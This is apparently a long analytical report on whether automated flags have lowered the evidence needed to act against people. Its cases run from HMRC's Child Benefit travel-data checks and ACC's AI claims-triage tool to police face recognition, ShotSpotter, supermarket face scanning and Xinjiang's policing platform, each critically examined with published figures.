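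A parliamentary committee found in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. In February 2024, a second parliamentary inquiry, into anti-fraud policy more broadly, found that all three branches of the state had been blind to people and their rights, and warned that it could happen again.

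This case gives the least support of the three to the idea that software lowered the standard. Officials and judges derived the full-repayment rule from their reading of a 2005 law, and it was in use before the risk model. The group investigations mostly began with suspicions about childminding agencies. The model helped determine which parents faced the rule, and its use of nationality made that selection unfair. The threshold formula requires much stronger evidence for a €10,000 demand than for a €200 one, but the Dutch authorities were willing to demand the larger sum over the same missing receipt.

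## How do checks change between a trial and a rollout?

Australia expanded Robodebt before anyone had properly evaluated its pilot. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), was more careful with a scheme to find parents who had moved abroad but still drew Child Benefit. It ran a pilot, measured the results and presented them to an oversight board. It then rolled out the scheme without one of the checks used to produce those results. The scheme matched a list of claimants against airline records and did not use AI.

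HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents may not have to confirm anything between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so payments to a family that has left the country can continue for years. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find these families using data from the Home Office, the interior ministry. Airlines send the Home Office passengers' details before a flight, so the records show who planned to travel, including people who then missed the plane or cancelled. The Home Office warned that HMRC couldn't use the data alone to decide where somebody lived.

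### The 2024 pilot

HMRC gave the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. It removed 79 for simple reasons, such as the claimant having died. Experienced compliance staff then looked up the rest in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. If a claimant seemed to have worked in the UK during or after the supposed absence, HMRC dropped the case and kept paying.

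This payroll check removed 527 people, or 12% of the original matches. It took some judgement, because a payment might be a pension from an old employer, and a company director can be on a British payroll while living elsewhere. It also couldn't clear anyone self-employed.

HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claimants and suspended their payments immediately. A letter asked them to prove that they lived in the UK, and HMRC ended the benefit of anyone who didn't reply. So the pilot already shifted the burden of proof to claimants, but only to those whom the payroll check had failed to clear. HMRC found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries. It forecast that the full scheme would save £14 for every pound spent, whereas the government usually expects at least £3 from this kind of work.

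### Why HMRC dropped the payroll check

HMRC had planned to staff the rollout with people who had done compliance work on tax credits, an older benefit that was closing. They weren't available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the enquiry, after payments had stopped. A workshop of operations staff, analysts and policy staff made this decision in May 2025. No single senior official was responsible for the scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risks of the change. HMRC's internal auditors later concluded that the decision had been made at too low a level, with too little challenge.

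HM Treasury's *Child Benefit* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, attributes the omission more vaguely to a wish "to streamline the process". That may also be true, but the staffing problem explains why the process needed streamlining. The number of flags was about to grow while the number of people able to check them was not, which is the third link in the chain described at the start. HMRC could have opened fewer cases until the experienced staff arrived.

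The people at the workshop moved the employment check from the beginning of the process to the end. They probably didn't think this lowered a standard, because HMRC still intended to check employment before it ended anyone's benefit. But HMRC suspended payments before making that check, and a suspension is already a consequential action for a family that relies on the money.

The oversight board, which reviews data sharing between departments, gave its final approval in July 2025, two months after the workshop. HMRC hadn't told the board about the change. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC didn't have to, because the board's remit covers data sharing and not what a department does with the data afterwards. So the board was relying on a 61% success rate that the matching and the payroll check had achieved together. It later said it would expect departments to mention major changes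 of this kind.

HMRC also lengthened the form for people who had flown to most European countries from 14 questions to 73, without testing the longer version. The Home Office searched for absences over the previous five years instead of 12 months, which nobody at HMRC had planned. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started, because the share of claimants who matched was about the same as in the pilot. The longer window made HMRC more likely to question a parent about a child who hadn't been born at the time of the absence.

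### The rollout

HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August 2025 and 5,240 in the week of 20 October. By the end of October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. Its staff made each decision to suspend, but without the payroll records they had little evidence beyond the match.

The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one family that never boarded its flight because a child had a seizure at the departure gate. Other people flew out and came back by ferry, which the data didn't cover. Many Northern Ireland residents fly home to Dublin and drive across the border, so a missing return flight is very weak evidence that one of them has emigrated. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 people in Northern Ireland, and 82 of them, about 10%, were ineligible.

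By mid-October HMRC knew from the volume of phone calls that something was wrong, but it opened more enquiries the following week than in any other. At the end of the month it stopped opening new ones, brought back a simplified payroll check and trained the temporary staff to carry it out. By mid-November they had cleared 5,327 claimants, whose payments HMRC restored automatically. These claimants were 22% of everyone HMRC had suspended, and the evidence that cleared them was in HMRC's own systems.

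The effective standard for a suspension fell between the pilot and the rollout, and we can see this without hit rates. In the pilot, even the weakest case rested on both a travel record and a search that had found no sign of a UK job. In the rollout, the travel record was enough, even when HMRC's payroll data contained evidence of a UK job.

### Comparing like with like

The pilot's 61% excludes people whom the payroll check removed before an enquiry, while the rollout's figures include them. The National Audit Office therefore compared outcomes as of April 2026 for all the matches HMRC investigated.

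| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 34% | 37% |
| Cleared by a payroll check | 13% | 22% |
| Still unresolved | 0% | 3% |

The drop from 54% to 38% is in the quality of the matches. The share of suspensions that were correct fell further, from 61% to 38%, because the pilot cleared people before suspending anyone. If HMRC had removed the 5,327 claimants first, it would have suspended 18,467 people, 9,010 of them (49%) correctly. By this rough calculation, dropping the check explains a little under half of the fall.

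The rest is harder to explain. HMRC says that from the autumn it let people confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents. The National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the evidence threshold for clearing a claimant, not for acting against one. Some people cleared by phone might have failed under the pilot's rules. HMRC adds that the simplified payroll check was less thorough and tended to favour the claimant. The five-year window, however, may have produced worse matches. The comparison can't separate these effects, so the whole 16-point difference can't be attributed to worse flags.

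The "confirmed ineligible" category also includes people whose benefit HMRC ended because they didn't reply, some of whom may have been living in the UK all along. The Detail reports that appeals overturned around 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility.

Other published rates vary much more, mainly because of when HMRC closed its cases. Marks (2026), a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive, reports that the claimant was ineligible in 8% of closed cases in November and December 2025, 27% in January, 41% in February and 39% by late July. Eligible families tended to send their evidence or pass the payroll check early, while most findings of ineligibility came after Christmas. Comparing the pilot's 61% with December's 8% would therefore have wrongly suggested that the scheme had failed.

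HMRC also made recording errors. In January 2026 it reported that at least 71% of the suspensions were wrong, and Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* gave the corresponding total. By March the figure had fallen to about 60%. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) explains that HMRC had included cases it had assessed but never opened.

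### Was it worth it?

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had assumed for the first year. The saving averages about £6,300 for each of the around 9,500 ineligible claims. HMRC also stopped payments to more than 14,000 eligible families, most for a matter of weeks, and later paid them the missing money. At the current rate of £27.05 a week for a first child, a ten-week stop would delay about £270.

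On these figures, HMRC could argue that being right 38% of the time was good enough. If each missed case costs £6,300, then under the threshold formula, suspending everyone is better than leaving everyone alone unless a wrongful suspension does more than about £3,900 of harm on average. The harm was probably less than that for many families, though not for all. But HMRC could have done better than either option by checking its payroll records first or asking for evidence before stopping the money.

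HMRC had little financial reason to do so. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. The calls, apologies and parliamentary inquiries must have cost it much more, but those came later. HMRC had monitored the number of ineligible claims and the losses it prevented, but had no targets for how claimants fared.

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything, and staff again check payroll first. The travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel, and HMRC leaves out people from Northern Ireland who travel to the Republic and children born after the absence. It initially capped new cases at 50 a week, while a separate team checked how staff had handled each one, and raised the cap to 100 in the second half of April.

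By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650. Almost half of the claimants in the closed enquiries were ineligible, close to the 49% calculated above. The final rate could be higher, because most of the enquiries that closed early in the first rollout involved eligible families.

Marks now expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million over five years that the government had announced. To make up some of the difference, HMRC and the Home Office may search for absences over a longer period, this time deliberately. They would exclude absences from before the benefit began and avoid investigating anyone twice for the same trip.

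### An AI tool for injury claims

New Zealand's state injury insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), went through a similar change from trial to rollout, and its tool does use AI. ACC pays weekly compensation to people whose injuries keep them off work. RNZ (2025), the public broadcaster, reported that the responsible minister had told ACC to reduce the number of people on it for more than a year. ACC's goal was for 11,675 of these long-term claimants to leave compensation in the year to June 2026, up from a record 8,000 the year before.

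*ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants* (Bradley, 2026) describes the tool from internal documents. The tool runs on Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older language model from Anthropic, and reads medical notes, scans, letters from health providers and transcripts of conversations with case managers. According to the documents, it should "correctly identify claims that can be suspended quickly by the clinical advisors". ACC withheld the prompts, so outsiders can't see what the model is instructed to look for.

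The trial began in October 2025 and covered people with bruises, sprains and strains who had been on compensation for 70 to 365 days. The model sorted each claim into "suspend", "client on track" or "cannot assess". A case manager reviewed the claims marked "suspend" and could send them to a clinical advisor.

ACC tried three versions. Bradley reports that the first flagged roughly 80% of claims for possible suspension and that staff later found these to be false positives. Bradley's wording leaves it unclear whether the 80% is the share of claims flagged or the share of flags that were wrong. The second version flagged far fewer claims. ACC settled on the third, which flagged about half and which it called more "balanced".

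When staff chose claims without the tool, clinical advisors recommended suspension in about 15% of the claims reviewed. With the tool, they did so in 23.5%.

### Better selection or a weaker standard?

Suppose 1,000 claims are eligible for screening, and advisors who read all of them would suspend 150, or 15%. The tool flags 500. If it picked them at random, about 75 would deserve suspension and the rate would stay at 15%. If it found all 150, the rate would be 30%. A rate of 23.5% means about 118 suspensions, so a tool that found a little under four in five of the right claims would produce ACC's result with advisors exactly as strict as before. (This assumes that the claims staff used to pick were typical of the ones the tool screened.)

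But a useless tool could produce the same figure if advisors became more willing to suspend any flagged claim. As with the police searches discussed under infra-marginality, the rate alone doesn't show where the threshold is.

Some details of the trial might have pushed reviewers towards suspension. ACC wanted to "increase the percentage" of decisions to suspend, and staff had to treat each flag as high priority and review it within 72 hours. A case manager who referred a claim had to explain "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury", which called for only reasons against the claimant. The advisor then had to say whether the clinical information supported a link between the symptoms and the injury. If the file contained little information, the honest answer might be no, even if the person was still injured.

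On the other hand, if the 23.5% refers to flagged claims, reviewers rejected more than three-quarters of the model's suggestions, so they weren't simply approving them. ACC could test this by mixing flagged and unflagged claims without telling the advisors which were which. If they still suspended 23.5% of the flagged ones, the rate would be due to the tool's selection of claims and not to the advisors knowing which ones it had flagged. It would also help to know how many suspensions claimants later overturned.

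### ACC's reply

ACC put the tool into full use in June 2026. It says that the model only finds cases and that people make every recommendation and decision. In *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026), ACC's deputy chief executive, Michael Frampton, called the tool "a more efficient way of identifying claims" for reviews that ACC had always done. He rejected an accusation by Warren Forster, a lawyer and claimants' advocate, that ACC was using it to cut costs.

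By late November the tool had flagged 2,117 claims. Bradley also gives 2,177 in one place, but Frampton's round figure of 2,100 fits the lower number better. He said half of the reviews changed nothing and the other half led ACC to increase, modify or suspend the person's entitlements, but he couldn't say how many fell into each group. The share suspended could therefore be as high as 50%, about twice the rate in the trial, or quite small if the tool also flags people who are receiving too little.

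The tool can't explain much of the recent rise in suspension letters. Walton reports that ACC sent 17,310 of them in 2021 and 68,147 between January and October 2026. The number had already doubled between 2024 and 2025, mostly before the trial began, and even if every flag had led to a letter, flags would account for only about 3% of the 2026 total. Frampton pointed out that ACC also sends these letters when someone reaches pension age and, more recently, when a medical certificate expires. He also said that ACC had hired hundreds of case managers over three years and expanded its clinical team by more than 30%. A couple of thousand flags in about five months shouldn't overwhelm that many people, so ACC may not face the shortage of skilled staff that led HMRC to drop its payroll check.

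After the trial, however, ACC widened the search to include people who have been on compensation for 50 days instead of 70. The trial included nobody in their first 70 days, so its 23.5% doesn't apply to claims between 50 and 70 days old. A person still off work with a sprain after 50 days is probably more likely to be recovering normally than one still off after 70, so a smaller share of these newer claims may deserve suspension. If advisors suspended the same share of them, that would be some evidence that they had begun to apply a lower standard.

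## When do police act on a computer-generated lead?

The Home Office warned HMRC that travel records alone couldn't show where a family lived. Many American police departments have a similar written rule that a face recognition match is a lead for detectives to investigate, not grounds for an arrest. An arrest requires probable cause, which detectives are supposed to establish with evidence that doesn't come from the software, such as fingerprints, phone records or stolen goods.

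Facial recognition software compares a picture from the crime, often a frame of security video, with a database of photographs and returns the faces that look most similar. A detective then picks one. St. Louis's policy describes these results as "nonscientific" and forbids officers from basing any decision on them alone.

### Arrests on a match alone

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined whether police follow the rule that a face recognition match needs independent evidence before an arrest. It identified 75 departments that use face recognition. Forty shared records of cases that led to arrests, and 23 of those gave enough detail to show whether officers looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the 23, in 12 states, arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies.

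The investigation doesn't give the total number of such arrests, and a department counts among the 15 whether it broke the rule once or fifty times. So we know police break the rule in many places, but not how often. Some of these arrests may have been correct. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four of them. One suspect pleaded guilty, and the other three cases were still pending.

The Post also found eight people whom police had wrongfully arrested after a face match. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) reports that police failed to check alibis in six of the eight cases and to collect key evidence in five. They overlooked the suspect's physical features in three and ignored contrary evidence in two. In Woodbridge, New Jersey, for example, police arrested Nijeer Parks even though DNA and fingerprints from a robbery pointed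 to another man.

One of the eight was Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four. In late 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St. Louis, and the resulting brain injury left him with almost no memory of the attack. Matthew Shute, a transit detective, spent months watching blurry video, asking around homeless shelters and phoning Feldman. Then he tried face recognition on a frame showing a hooded man with a surgical mask over part of his face. The software returned several names, and Shute built a case against Gatlin, who had no apparent connection to the scene.

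Police showed Feldman six photographs. He put Gatlin's aside and pointed to another man, then said he wasn't sure. A detective encouraged him to imagine the two men in stocking caps, and Feldman chose Gatlin. Police had no other evidence when they filed their complaint, in which they wrote only that Gatlin "has been identified". Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge excluded the identification in February 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

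The chain of four links doesn't explain this case well. Shute had one case and months to work on it, rather than a queue of flags to rush through, and he had run out of other ideas. The software gave him his only suspect, and he then seems to have looked for support for the match instead of testing it. More detectives might not have helped.

### Why a witness may add so little

When software has chosen a suspect for his resemblance to the attacker, a witness who notices the same resemblance adds very little evidence. Police could cite Feldman's identification of Gatlin as a second piece of evidence for his arrest, but it has this weakness.

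Suppose that one innocent person in 100,000 looks enough like the attacker to fool a witness. The St. Louis database holds more than 250,000 mug shots, so it would contain two or three such people. Even if the attacker's own photograph is there too, a detective who picks one of these faces at random will more likely than not pick an innocent person. If the attacker has never been arrested in the area, every candidate is innocent. The witness can't correct the mistake, because all of these people look right to him. (The one in 100,000 is invented, and real software would probably rank the true face above most lookalikes if the picture were clear.)

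A line-up is more useful when police suspect somebody for a reason other than appearance, such as a phone that was near the scene. An innocent suspect would then resemble the attacker only by chance, so recognition by a witness is new information. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post that police may effectively "trick" a witness by including a face that software chose.

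A trained examiner isn't a complete safeguard either. In Michigan, Jennifer Coulson went through hundreds of possible matches for a man who had stolen watches and chose Robert Williams after studying details such as his lips and facial hair. She was wrong, and Detroit police arrested him partly because of her finding.

It is harder to say whether face recognition lowered the standard for arrest. Police relied on weak eyewitness evidence long before they had the technology. The National Registry of Exonerations lists 986 American exonerations since 1989 that involved a mistaken identification, more than a quarter of the total. Few departments keep the records of face recognition searches needed for a before-and-after comparison.

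Police can corroborate a computer-generated lead when they make the effort. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators supplemented face recognition with phone location data and social media posts, and the investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions.

### Wrongful arrests since then

ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* adds newer American cases. US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 on a warrant that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained. Police in Orlando, Florida, arrested Beau Burgess that August. These lists must be incomplete, because police and prosecutors rarely disclose that they used face recognition. At the time of the Post's investigation, only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure.

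In Britain, Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, for a burglary in a city he had never visited. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that facial recognition software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage, and that police held him for almost ten hours. Seven of the eight people in the Post's cases were Black. In US government tests in 2019, some programs misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men. If a department applies the same match rule to everyone, a match from such a program is weaker evidence against people in some groups than in others.

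Detroit changed its rules in 2024, when it settled with Williams for $300,000. Its officers must now find independent evidence before they ask for an arrest warrant. This is stricter than calling a match a lead, because somebody can check for the evidence when officers request the warrant. The check only works if the request includes how police found the suspect, and the complaint against Gatlin left that out.

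British policy may be moving towards wider searches. In *Sainsbury's are using facial recognition* (2026), the campaign group Big Brother Watch urged supporters to respond to a Home Office consultation on face recognition. The news digest Crow's Nest reported in *Sainsbury's banned a 58-year-old customer…* (2026) that the government was considering in December whether to let police search the photographs of the DVLA, which issues driving licences. A search of 50 million photographs would be much more likely to include the real offender than a search of mug shots, but at the invented rate above it would also include about 500 lookalikes.

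### Can a score justify a stop?

A brief stop requires only reasonable suspicion, so an algorithm's output might be enough to justify one. *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (Rich, 2016) examines this question for algorithms that learn patterns from past data and use them to pick out people who are probably involved in crime.

American courts assess suspicion in two steps. They establish what the officer knew, then ask whether those facts justified suspicion. Older tools mostly help with the first step, as when a plate reader identifies a car's owner. Rich argues that a suspicion algorithm also takes over part of the second, because it interprets the facts. He concludes that an officer may consider its prediction but shouldn't rely on it alone. The law requires a judgement on all the circumstances, and the algorithm can use only those in its data.

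*Glover* is an obvious problem for Rich's view that police need more than an algorithm's prediction, since the Supreme Court let a deputy stop a truck on little more than a plate match. But the Court also said that further facts could remove the suspicion, for example if the owner was in his sixties and the driver was a woman in her twenties. An officer therefore can't ignore what he sees because a database gave him a reason to stop someone. The two positions differ mainly when he sees nothing that strengthens or weakens the suspicion. Under *Glover*, he can still act on the match, while Rich would want more evidence.

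It also matters what a score predicts. Even an accurate estimate that somebody might commit a crime this year isn't evidence that he is committing one now or committed the one under investigation. (A model of New York's street stops, which does estimate whether a particular stop will find a weapon, comes up under "When has cheaper flagging kept or raised the standard?")

### Chicago's list

In March 2013, Chicago police put 426 people on a Strategic Subjects List, which was supposed to help prevent gun violence. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated this pilot for the research organisation RAND in *Predictions put into practice*. For each person, the model counted the homicide victims who had previously been arrested with that person and, separately, those who had been arrested with one of that person's fellow arrestees. It gave more weight to recent links.

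This first version of the model estimated a person's risk of being killed, not of killing anyone. That risk could be hundreds of times the general public's and still be low. Saunders and colleagues note that a "very high risk" person might have a 1% chance a year of involvement in a homicide.

Police headquarters gave commanders little guidance on how to use the list, and most commanders did little with it. The researchers observed 48 presentations at the department's management meetings, and more than two-thirds didn't mention it. Officers in seven of the 22 districts went looking for people on the list. Officers in ten others were told to make contact if they happened to notice someone on it, especially if that person was acting suspiciously.

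Saunders and colleagues measured the list's effect by comparing people on it with similar people who weren't, which was possible because headquarters had left out some people with high scores. Being on the list didn't change a person's chance of being shot or killed, but those on it were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings.

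If so, officers used a prediction about possible victims as a lead against possible offenders. The study doesn't show whether they arrested anyone on weaker evidence, because a lead can also direct a detective to good evidence. Chicago also didn't assign people to the list at random, so those on it may have differed from the comparison group in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Chicago stopped using the list in 2019.

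### Home visits and predicted places

The Tampa Bay Times reported in 2020 that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, scored residents using their criminal records and repeatedly sent deputies to the homes of people on the resulting list, often without evidence of a new crime. Deputies went to one 15-year-old's home at least 21 times in about five months. In 2024 the office settled a lawsuit and admitted that it had violated residents' constitutional rights.

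A single knock on the door is a mild action, and police need very little evidence for it. A score that could justify one visit doesn't necessarily justify 21. The harm adds up, as with repeated pauses to Dana's benefit, but each new visit also gives deputies another chance to act on the same old information.

Other software predicted places instead of people. The Markup, an investigative news site, examined 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Each gave a type of crime, a location and a police shift. Fewer than 100 matched a crime that was later reported, a success rate below 0.5%. Crime at any one place during any one shift is rare, so it would be fairer to compare this rate with the rate for the places officers would have gone anyway. Plainfield's police said they had hardly used the predictions.

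Saunders and colleagues describe two earlier field experiments with mixed results. One, whose authors included developers of the software, found that the software predicted crime better than human analysts did and that the patrols it directed reduced crime. The other found no reduction in property crime compared with ordinary mapping of crime hot spots.

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and part of its business went to SoundThinking, the company that makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter. Police now use technology more to identify people and vehicles or to locate events. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition, has told potential investors that 3,100 American police departments use its tools. In early December 2026, Crow's Nest listed new face recognition vans in the Thames Valley, nine police drones in Renton, Washington, and new safeguards for licence plate readers in Santa Fe.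 Immigration officers also scan faces, as covered under "What happens when whole populations are screened?"

### Gunshots that leave no evidence

ShotSpotter uses microphones around a city to detect bangs and locate their source. An algorithm flags sounds that could be gunfire, a company employee listens to them, and police receive the ones the employee approves. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), from the Chicago Office of Inspector General, tracks the outcomes of alerts from January 2020 to May 2021.

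| Outcome | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Police went to the scene | 50,176 | 100% |
| Police recorded a probable gun crime | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| Police documented at least one stop | 1,056 | 2.1% |
| Those stops produced a gun | 152 | 0.3% |

Police recorded no outcome at all for about 8,300 alerts. Leaving those out raises the gun-crime share to 10.9%.

Some of the remaining 90% of alerts may also be real gunfire, because a shooter can leave before police arrive and officers may not find the casings. Residents often don't report gunfire either. The inspector general cites research from Washington, DC, in which only 12.4% of shooting incidents led to an emergency call about the noise. But officers can't tell whether the sound came from a firework or a shooter who left, so they don't learn what caused most alerts.

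The company replied that the report didn't reflect badly on its accuracy, which it put at 97% based on feedback from police customers. That figure and the 9.1% can both be right. If a mistake counts only when a customer reports it, an alert that officers can neither confirm nor rule out counts as correct. So we can't determine from either number what share of alerts were gunshots. A controlled test with known gunshots and fireworks would be better evidence, as with the drug-sniffing dog in *Harris*.

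After St. Louis installed gunshot sensors, police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80%, but crime didn't fall significantly as a result. A study of 68 large metropolitan counties found that the sensors had no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. New York City's comptroller reported that police confirmed shootings for only 13% of the city's alerts in June 2023. Chicago switched its system off in September 2024.

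### From an alert to a neighbourhood's reputation

The inspector general also found officers using old alerts to justify new stops. A search found 1,366 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but didn't match any alert record. Staff read 72 of these and found ten in which officers cited how often alerts occurred in the area as a reason for the stop or for what they did during it. Only one of those ten stops led to an arrest, of a man who had run from police and dropped a gun.

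In another of the ten, a man crossing the street swore at officers and gave them the middle finger. The officers saw something heavy in his hoodie pocket and wrote that they believed it might be a gun, partly because of the "many Shot Spotter alerts" nearby. They patted him down and found no weapon.

The Supreme Court has held that being in a high-crime area isn't enough for reasonable suspicion but may contribute to it. A history of confirmed shootings might reasonably count toward that suspicion. A history of gunshot alerts is weaker evidence because police never confirmed most of them, yet an officer can count each one as a known shooting. Alerts also depend on where the city put its microphones. Chicago had installed them in 12 of its 22 police districts, so an equally violent street in one of the other ten would have almost no alert history.

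This is the clearest sign in the Chicago data that an easily generated flag changed the grounds for acting. The sample is small, though, and the inspector general didn't compare these stops with earlier ones. Officers probably cited high-crime areas before they had ShotSpotter, and some may now be making the same claim in more precise-sounding terms.

### Face recognition in shops

A shop doesn't need probable cause to ask somebody to leave, so it can largely set its own standard of evidence. Facewatch, a British company, scans shoppers' faces and compares them with a list of people accused of theft, aggression or other bad behaviour by the businesses that use its service. Big Brother Watch (2025) points out that a shop can put someone on the list without any investigation or conviction.

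The supermarket chain Sainsbury's announced a trial of facial recognition in two stores in September 2025. SC Media's *Sainsbury's expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the chain was using the system in more than 55 stores and planned to reach 200 by the end of the year. Sainsbury's says that 90% of the people the system identifies don't come back. This may show that it deters thieves, but an innocent person on its watchlist would probably stay away too.

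On 7 November 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's in Bromley, south-east London, ordered Monia Indge to leave. Indge, a 58-year-old former teacher with terminal cancer, was shopping with her husband. Security guards escorted her out without explaining why, and staff told her she was banned for life. Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026) reports that an employee had confused her with the person in a Facewatch alert. Two weeks earlier, staff at another London branch had wrongly told Oleh Sinkevych to leave and refused to say why.

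Facewatch says that in both cases its software correctly flagged the person it was looking for, and that the human check failed. Sainsbury's gave a similar explanation for what happened to two other customers, Warren Rajah and Matt Arnold. The Independent's *Sainsbury's slammed after facial recognition error mistook customer for offender* covers Rajah's case. Staff told Arnold to leave in August, although he had scanned his shopping and his loyalty card. Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (2026) adds that a trained manager is supposed to review every match, and that Sainsbury's puts the system's accuracy at 99.98%.

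If the companies are right, that figure leaves out the mistake that led to all four ejections, which was that employees picked out the wrong shopper after the software recognised a face on camera. Better software wouldn't fix this, but staff could compare the alert photograph with the customer's face before saying anything. Sinkevych thinks the system leads employees to "switch off their own judgement". That fits what happened, although staff may also have been hurrying to catch someone before they left.

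The customers then had to clear their own names. Guards pointed Indge to a QR code on a poster, which led to Facewatch's website, and she spent days trying. Sainsbury's apologised after ten days and offered her a £150 voucher. It had offered Rajah £75. Sums this small give the company little reason to slow down its staff. Bad publicity may cost it more, though, and it did pause the system at Arnold's branch.

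## What happens when whole populations are screened?

Unlike the transit detective in St. Louis, who began with a crime, a government that screens a whole population often begins with neither a crime nor a suspect. It picks a criterion, such as an arrest record or an app on a phone, applies it to everyone, and treats whoever matches as a suspect. The match is then the only reason to look at that person, so there is no earlier evidence that might expose a mistake. Because guilty people are usually a small share of the population, most of those who match may be innocent.

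Dana's agency also screened everyone, but it was checking a definite fact that people could prove with a payslip. Some governments screen for something vaguer, such as extremism or an intention to commit terrorism, and an innocent person has no document that disproves that.

A screen can harm many people because the agency began to accept weaker evidence, or because it had always accepted weak evidence and now applies that standard to more people. Bringing back the old checks would help in the first case, but in the second there may be none to bring back.

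### Xinjiang's policing platform

Police in Xinjiang, in western China, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) reports what researchers found when they took apart the mobile app that connects officials to the platform. Officials use the app to enter details about residents and receive instructions through it to investigate people the platform has flagged. Human Rights Watch describes the platform as part of a campaign that subjected 13 million Turkic Muslims to heightened repression.

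Much of the behaviour that drew attention was legal and ordinary, such as using an unusual amount of electricity, avoiding the front door, rarely talking to neighbours, enthusiastically collecting money for a mosque, and having WhatsApp on a phone. Little of this flagging requires advanced AI. Human Rights Watch found that the platform worked largely through simple "if A, then B" rules.

Officially, a person reviewed each flag. For high electricity use, the app prompted an official to find out the reason and record whether it seemed suspicious. A leaked police bulletin, described in The Irish Times' *China Cables*, gives the results of such reviews in four areas of southern Xinjiang, where the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious over six days in June 2017.

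| What officials did after checking | People | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Detained them on criminal grounds | 706 | 3% |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Could not act on them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Not accounted for in these figures | 419 | 2% |

Officials in Xinjiang therefore locked up 89% of the people they dealt with. If they cleared anyone that week, it was probably some of the remaining 419. American bank staff, by comparison, dismiss or merge the great majority of their alerts.

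A rate this high probably means that officials detained flagged people unless they found a reason to let them go. Another leaked bulletin, about users of the file-sharing app Zapya, supports this reading, because it told officials to send people to "training" if they couldn't rule out suspicion. The rate could in principle also mean that the flags were very accurate, but the triggers make that hard to believe.

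The Chinese embassy in London called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news". It said that Xinjiang has no detention camps, only vocational centres for preventing terrorism, and that its measures have nothing to do with religious groups. ICIJ, the consortium of journalists that published the leak, reports that linguists and specialists on the region consider the documents authentic, and that former detainees corroborated their contents.

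The bulletins don't show how police treated suspects before the campaign, so they can't show that the standard fell. They suggest that the authorities set a very low standard from the start. Adrian Zenz, a researcher who reviewed the documents, told Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019) that the government had planned from the outset how to lock people in and keep them for at least a year. On this view, the platform supplied names for an existing policy of mass internment. But without the platform, officials would have struggled to find 24,412 people in six days.

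### The American terrorism watchlist

People, not software, choose the names on the US terrorism watchlist. Intelligence agencies, police, embassies and foreign governments nominate them, and analysts review each nomination at several stages. Computers then check travellers, visa applicants and drivers at traffic stops against the list by matching names and other identity details, which doesn't require AI.

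The usual standard for listing someone is reasonable suspicion, according to *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's auditors. A nominator needs specific information suggesting that the person has engaged, is engaging or intends to engage in terrorism. The same standard let a Kansas deputy stop a truck. Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* objects that agencies can list people who probably don't meet the criteria. A listing can last for years and affect much more than travel, and some people allege that banks froze their accounts because of one. Under the threshold formula, a standard suited to a few minutes at the roadside is too low for such consequences, though it could be acceptable if a listing led only to a longer bag search.

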